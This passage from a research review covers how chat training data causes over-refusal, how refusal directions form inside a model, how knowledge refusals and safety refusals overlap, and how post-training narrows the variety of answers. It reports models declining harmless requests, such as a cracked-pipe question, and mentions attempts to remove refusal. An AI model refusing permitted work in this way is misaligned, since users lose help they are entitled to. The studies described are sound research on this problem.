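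In a further experiment, every harmful request in the training data contained one of five words (drug, kill, money, steal or shoot). Each version of the data included a refusal statement only in the responses to requests with one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. After training, Llama answered fewer harmless requests containing that word. The share it answered fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot" and from 64% to 52% for "steal". The share fell for every word in all four models, although some drops amount to only a few requests out of 50. The effect sometimes extended to other words. Llama's share for "money" fell from 60% to 36% when the statement accompanied "money", and to 42% when it accompanied a different word.

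Yet the wording of refusals may matter less than its repetition. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, the four models answered 45–65% of the lookalikes, and each answered fewer than with explanations alone. Asked how to fix a cracked pipe, a model trained this way thanked the user and recommended a plumber. The models probably learned the phrase as the opening of a cautious response because it appeared only in the safety examples. Kim and Kim also replaced the standard refusal statement with 15 different ones. This raised the share of lookalikes answered by 8 to 15 points in three of the models and left Gemma's unchanged, but none of them did as well as with explanations alone. Mistral also complied with 10% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, up from 1%.

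The wording of safety examples can also cause over-refusal when the examples are only in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Kim and Kim added two more examples of unsafe requests to the URIAL prompt, which Lin and colleagues had used in place of chat training. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 83% of the lookalikes when the safety examples in the prompt contained only explanations, and 59% when they also contained refusal statements.

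These experiments used only SFT, and safety examples made up a fifth of the data, about four times their share in Olmo 3's data. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 83% of the lookalikes while complying with 7% of AdvBench requests, so full post-training can reach a better balance than most of the versions tested here. Because Meta has not published the data, it is impossible to tell how much of that balance comes from the wording of its refusals.

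### Repeated openings and the directions behind refusal

The same repetition may help explain why a single direction in a model's activations can control so many refusals. Labunets proposes that this concentration comes partly from training on refusals that begin alike. His measure of concentration is the stable rank of a matrix,

stable rank = sum of squared singular values ÷ largest squared singular value.

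Singular values measure how far the rows of a matrix extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and 10 if they extend equally along ten of these directions.

Now build a matrix with one row for each refusal in the training data and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Put a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. The squared singular values of this matrix are simply the number of refusals that begin with each token. Their sum is the total number of refusals, so

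stable rank = total refusals ÷ refusals with the commonest first token = 1 ÷ (share of the commonest first token).

The stable rank here is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common first token. If 90 of 100 refusals begin "I'm sorry" and none of the others starts with "I", the stable rank is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. With ten equally common openings that all start with different tokens, it is 1/0.1, or 10. "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "I apologise" count as the same because all three start with "I". If five of the ten openings started with "I", that token would have a share of 50% and the stable rank would be 2.

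The first tokens affect the activations through the training loss. The last layer scores each token by how well the final activation matches that token's vector. For the first token of a refusal, the gradient of the loss with respect to the final activation is

gradient = average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities − vector of the correct token.

Training moves the activation roughly towards the vector of the correct token. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations for all harmful requests towards the same vector, whereas varied openings push them towards several.

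Labunets tested how the variety of refusal openings affects the Instruct version of OLMo 2 1B. He paired 80 harmful requests with short refusals, varying the number of different first tokens from 1 to 16, and calculated the gradients without training the model. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of different first tokens, and it was about twice as high in a middle layer as in the last one. He then trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, each with a different number of openings, and compared the copies once each refused about 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the activations for refused questions spread over more directions, and refusal depended less on any single direction.

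This is good evidence for a link between data and representation in one small model. But that model had learned to refuse before the experiment began, the training used only a few dozen questions, and the analysis covers only the first token. Even when Labunets chose requests whose refusals in the training data began in many ways, the model's own refusals of them began in far fewer. He doubts that varied openings alone would fully protect against attempts to remove refusal. Mistral's higher compliance with harmful requests after training on 15 different statements is another reason for caution.

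### Knowledge refusals and safety refusals

Chat data can teach a model to decline questions it can't answer as well as requests it shouldn't fulfil. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on both kinds of refusal, one after the other in each order and together in a shuffled mixture. The safety data also taught the models to answer harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. The table shows scores on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA (trivia), and how many of XSTest's harmless requests the models refused.

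| Model and training | MMLU | GSM8K | TriviaQA, correct | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62.9% | 65.5% | 63.1% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8% | 66.6% | 57.5% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6% | 35.3% | 42.2% | 74.8% |
| Mixed | 55.4% | 52.3% | 37.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.0% | 62.6% | 45.3% | 35.3% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 70.5% | 70.1% | 44.8% | 18.2% |
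| Safety, then knowledge | 61.5% | 60.2% | 41.1% | 65.8% |
| Mixed | 64.3% | 61.6% | 40.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 71.2% | 47.6% | 68.2% | 82.8% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 69.6% | 51.8% | 67.5% | 32.4% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 60.3% | 45.3% | 43.6% | 84.2% |
| Mixed | 62.5% | 46.3% | 42.7% | 35.8% |

Training on knowledge refusals before safety refusals mostly preserved general ability. The reverse order lowered it, severely in Llama. Son and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that early safety training suppresses responses in general before knowledge training can make refusal more selective.

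The results for each kind of data alone suggest another factor. Knowledge training alone raised the share of harmless requests that Llama refused from 26% to 60%, while safety training alone lowered it to 12%. The safety data's answers to lookalikes can correct the over-refusal caused by the knowledge data, but only if the safety data comes last. This could account for most of the over-refusal in Llama and Qwen, but not for all the damage to general ability. Llama's MMLU score was 65.5% after knowledge training alone and 57.4% after safety training alone, so the combination or its order must have contributed to the drop to 46.6% after both.

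Comparisons within the study are more reliable than its absolute refusal rates. Son and colleagues report that Gemma-2-9B-it refused 83% of XSTest's harmless requests, but Kim and Kim found that the same model answered 76% of them. The two teams used different judges, but a gap this large suggests that something else in the testing also differed.

Training on either kind of refusal also affected the other kind. After safety training alone, the share of TriviaQA questions that the models declined rose from 17% to 32% in Llama, from 25% to 40% in Qwen and from 12% to 42% in Gemma. All three also gave fewer correct answers, so they were declining some questions they could previously answer.

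Such spillover would be easy to explain if the two kinds of refusal shared a mechanism. To look for one, Son and colleagues wrote 213 groups of four closely matched requests. For example, all four requests in a group might ask how to find a phone number. One asks for the number of someone who doesn't exist, which calls for a knowledge refusal, and another asks for a private person's number, which calls for a safety refusal. The other two are versions of these that the model can properly answer. The researchers kept only groups in which all six models (the three originals and the versions trained on knowledge refusals first) refused and answered as intended, so the set contains only clear cases.

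The researchers computed a direction for each kind of refusal from the difference in average activation between the refused and answerable versions. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. This was also true of the original models, so the overlap did not come from the researchers' own training. They also report that each direction, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.92–0.95 along the line midway between the two. This follows from the cosine similarity, so it is not separate evidence. If the similarity is c, the component is √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.94 for c = 0.75.

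The two kinds of refusal are still distinguishable. A probe trained to separate refused from answerable requests in the safety pairs classified 81–86% of the knowledge pairs correctly, but a probe trained on the knowledge pairs classified only 58–63% of the safety pairs correctly (guessing would give 50%). Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusal relies more on the shared part. However, many of the knowledge refusals concern invented people or things, so the second probe may have learned to detect unfamiliar names, which would not help it classify safety requests.

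The two kinds differ clearly only in the last few layers. In Llama, the shared direction makes words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely, while the difference between the directions separates "legal" and "privacy" from words such as "presently". Adding the part specific to one kind could also change the reason a model gave for refusing. Son and colleagues describe this as committing to a refusal first and specifying the reason later. The shared part also fits the behaviour of the original LLaMA base model, which often claimed not to understand harmful requests when its refusal direction was strengthened.

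Because of this overlap, developers who add refusals of one kind have reason to test the other kind too. Training a model to admit ignorance could make it decline harmless requests that sound dangerous, and training it to refuse dangerous requests could make it decline trivia questions.

### From flat refusals to partial answers

Most of these experiments classify responses as compliance or refusal, but many requests call for a partial answer. For example, a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix could come from a worried parent or from someone who wants to hurt people. The model could list the combinations to avoid and explain what to do after an accident, without giving quantities or a procedure.

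When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a change in this direction called safe completion. Its earlier refusal training had taught models either to comply fully or to decline, depending on how harmful the request seemed. In safe completion, the reward during reinforcement learning depends on the answer instead. Answers that break OpenAI's safety policies are penalised, more heavily for more serious violations. Answers within the policies earn more reward the more helpful they are, and a refusal can earn some reward if it gives a reason and offers a safe alternative. The explanations in Kim and Kim's data are a modest step in the same direction, since they often end with safer advice.

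Partial answers are harder to evaluate than refusals. When a harmless request resembles a harmful one, Kim and Kim's strict criteria count a response as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds what the user asked for. That is reasonable for a question about balloons, where nothing needs to be withheld. But when the answer has both harmless and harmful uses, a partial answer might be the best response, and a grader has to judge which details were safe to give.

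Later fine-tuning can make a model less likely to give the flat refusals or partial answers that a developer trained it to give, even when the new data is harmless.

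## How chat data narrows the range of answers

A base model given the same prompt many times writes a wide range of continuations, some of them poor or off topic. A chat model's answers are usually better but more alike. Post-training raises the probability of the responses that developers want, which lowers the probability of everything else. How much variety this removes depends on the training stage, the data and how variety is measured.

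### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens. At a single position it is e^H, where H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, in natural logarithms. Suppose four tokens can follow "The old woman lived in a", with these invented probabilities:

| | Probabilities | Entropy | Branching factor |
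|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| Chat model | 0.9, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.43 | 1.5 |

Both models allow the same four words, but the chat model nearly always picks the first. For a whole answer of N tokens, the branching factor is

B = exp(total entropy of the answer ÷ N).

If every position in a ten-token answer were like this one, the base model would have the equivalent of about 360,000 equally likely answers and the chat model about 70.

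In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-training typically divided the branching factor by two to five. At the start of an answer, where base and chat models differ most, it could fall tenfold, for instance from 12 to 1.2.

The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer. This happens in base models too, even when the prompt is a string of random characters, so chat data is not the main cause. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and chat models. Post-training lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early decline steeper.

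One experiment measured the branching factor of OLMo 2 checkpoints as they wrote stories, to find which training stage reduces it most. The table shows the reduction from each stage.

| Model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

SFT had the larger effect in the smaller model and DPO in the larger one. In a separate set of published checkpoints, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning then lowered it to 2.17. No stage is always the main cause of the narrowing, at least on this one story-writing task. The branching factor counts tokens rather than ideas, so one story in ten wordings can score as high as ten different stories.

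### Three lines of training from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared the answers' meanings instead. They gave 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, prompts from 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to fiction. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times. A separate network turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers averaged the distances between the 16 embeddings. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, not the reasoning.

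The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, unlike the Think and Instruct lines. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line shows most clearly that SFT does not always narrow a model. Its SFT stage starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, which retained 38% of the base model's variety, and raises this to 62%. Two rounds of training with the same kind of loss had opposite effects. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, because two models wrote the Think responses and the Instruct responses came from more sources. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their tasks and in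 whether they include reasoning. An experiment that varied only the number of source models would be a better test.

DPO removed most of the advantage of the broader data. The Instruct line lost 23 points of variety, while the Think line, which had little left, lost only 4, and the two lines ended with almost the same variety. Broader SFT data may therefore add little variety to a finished model if preference tuning narrows its answers afterwards.

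The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of their variety but improved much less than Instruct and Think. On GSM8K, they solved 50–61% of problems in a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. So their variety is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety in a model that has become a good assistant.

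### Similar content in different forms

After post-training, the Olmo 3 models often expressed the same meaning in more varied words. On story prompts, the Think model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A measure based only on word sequences would not have detected this loss of variety in meaning.

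Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, separate content from form with 25 measures. They compared responses from 18 chat models to 279 open-ended prompts, after removing instructions about style and format from the prompts. For each measure they calculated the average distance between two responses from the same model, between responses from different models, and between random pairs that usually answer different prompts. Their index of similarity between models is

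N = (random − different models) / (random − same model).

N is 1 if responses from two different models differ no more than two responses from the same model do, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs.

| Property | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Overlap in wording | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
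| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

The models say broadly similar things, but each opens and lays out its responses in its own way. The method partly explains the high value for meaning, because two responses to the same prompt share a subject and random pairs usually don't.

A related problem affects *Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which treated an embedding similarity above 0.8 as a sign that responses had converged. It reported that 61% of pairs of responses to the same prompt exceeded this threshold. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20–32% of same-prompt pairs exceeded it even when the two responses gave different ideas. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, though some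 convergence remains.

Qiu and colleagues also followed two post-training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Distinctive openings and headings appeared during SFT, and the two models' habits then moved further apart. But their content became more similar, with the average distance in meaning falling from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI developed both pipelines, so similar preference data could explain part of this convergence.

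How similar models are to each other can also change independently of how much each model repeats itself. Among five families of open models released from 2024 to 2026, responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models became less alike on 14 of 21.

### Removing errors and losing alternatives

Part of the narrowing is intentional. A user with an arithmetic problem wants the right answer every time, and a narrower model is more reliable. In tests on science and mathematics questions, Yang and colleagues found that poorly chosen sampling settings lowered the base Llama-3-70B's accuracy by 19% relative to its usual score, but the Instruct version's by only 3%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the losses were 31% for the base model and 20% for the Instruct version.

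Wrong answers vary, so removing them lowers the measured variety even if the model keeps every good alternative. To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distances again among correct answers only. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average distance between all answers falls from 0.30 to 0.10 after post-training, and the distance between correct answers falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The total loss is 0.20 and the loss among correct answers is 0.10, so half of the narrowing affects good answers. These are the actual shares:

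| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Nearly all of the measured loss of variety on HumanEval came from removing programs that did not work, while most of the loss on IFEval came from removing acceptable answers.

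Losing correct alternatives makes a model benefit less when a developer samples many answers and takes a majority vote. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49% in a single attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. Agreement between samples is also a poor sign that an answer is true if the model has settled on a mistake. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate.

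Stories and moral questions have no answer key, so no such split is possible. On story prompts, the effective number of distinct answers among the 16 samples fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in the finished Think and Instruct models. But a judging model picked their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The finished models are therefore better for someone who wants one story, but probably worse for someone who wants ten different ones. The loss of variety is more worrying on prompts about contested values, where the Think model had 78% less than the base model. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether any viewpoints disappeared or, if so, which ones.

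It is also unclear how varied the answers should be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither Schaeffer's team nor Jiang's had a reliable set of human responses to the same prompts. The models' answers to this prompt may be less varied than people's, or the models may have learned to favor a comparison that people also favor.

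### What the four views predict

The persona selection model predicts the loss of variety most directly. If a base model can continue a prompt as many different writers would, and post-training selects one of them, the answers should become more alike in content as well as form. The large drop in variety on questions about values fits this prediction. However, one character can still tell many stories, so the account does not predict how large the loss will be.

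The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts a narrower range of formats, and some evidence suggests that format can also narrow the rest of the answer. Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama-3-70B write answers, with the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplying a word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor fell. So the base model could already produce predictable answers once it had the right opening. But format alone does not explain why correct solutions to the same problem become more alike.

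If chat data teaches a model new abilities, wrong answers should disappear, as they did on HumanEval, but good alternative answers need not disappear with them. If developers can teach assistant behaviour during pre-training, equally narrow examples should have a similar effect at that stage, though none of these studies tests this.

A simpler explanation, compatible with all four views, is that the SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the training responses. If those responses cover few ideas, the model's responses will too. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) add that SFT neglects rare patterns in its data and makes the model lose some of its earlier knowledge. They report that changing the loss to counter both problems kept answers more varied without lowering their quality.

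### Prompting for variety

Rewording a request widens the range of answers somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five variations on "Write a metaphor about" a topic, across 12 topics and 15 models. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled one measure of the spread of the responses' embeddings, from 43.7 to 120.2. Among responses whose idea was clear, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

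Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested two stronger prompts for story writing on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked the model either to brainstorm before writing or to write several different stories in one conversation. Another model labelled each story's setting, genre and six other attributes. Both prompts increased the variety of these labels, but neither raised it to the level of the base models. The gap was wider in larger models, because variety increased with size in base models and usually decreased with size in chat models.

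Karouzos and colleagues found that switching off a Think model's written reasoning also left its final answers about as similar as before, and that it lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 18 points.

### More varied chat data

Training on varied human answers works better, at least for survey questions. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the chance that two independent answers to the same question agree,

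C = Σ p², with the sum over the possible answers,

and divided the model's C by that of the people it was meant to imitate. A ratio of 2 means that the model's answers agree twice as often as people's do. They started with four instruct models and three large opinion surveys. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After SFT on about 3,000 human answers, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. With fewer examples, the model that had started closest to 1 first got worse, reaching 2.2 on one survey.

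In a repeat of the experiment with computer programs, two of the models began with more variety than human programmers and two with less. SFT on human solutions moved all four towards the human level.

Springer and colleagues, by contrast, found that more SFT examples made answers less varied. The difference probably comes from the data. More examples bring the variety of a model's answers closer to that of its training responses, which varied little in Springer's chat data and more in the surveys.

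A model can match the variety of people's answers without matching their opinions. If 70% of people say yes to a question and 30% say no, C is 0.58, and it is also 0.58 for a model that says no 70% of the time. Choosing from a list of survey answers is much simpler than writing a reply. A developer who wants an assistant would also not copy the full range of human answers, which includes mistakes.

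Springer and colleagues try to keep the base model's range of subjects while teaching it to write good responses. They add short labels for topic, genre and similar properties to the pre-training documents, so the model learns to write a label before a text. In SFT the responses have labels too, but the labels don't count towards the loss, just as the user's words don't in ordinary SFT. The finished model first writes a label, with roughly the variety it learned in pre-training, and then writes a response to match. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the base model and a model trained with ordinary SFT.

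Another remedy leaves the chat model unchanged. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, describes a system that switches between a chat model and its base model from one token to the next, and reports better combinations of variety and quality than either model gave alone. The extra variety comes from the base model, so the method requires access to both models.
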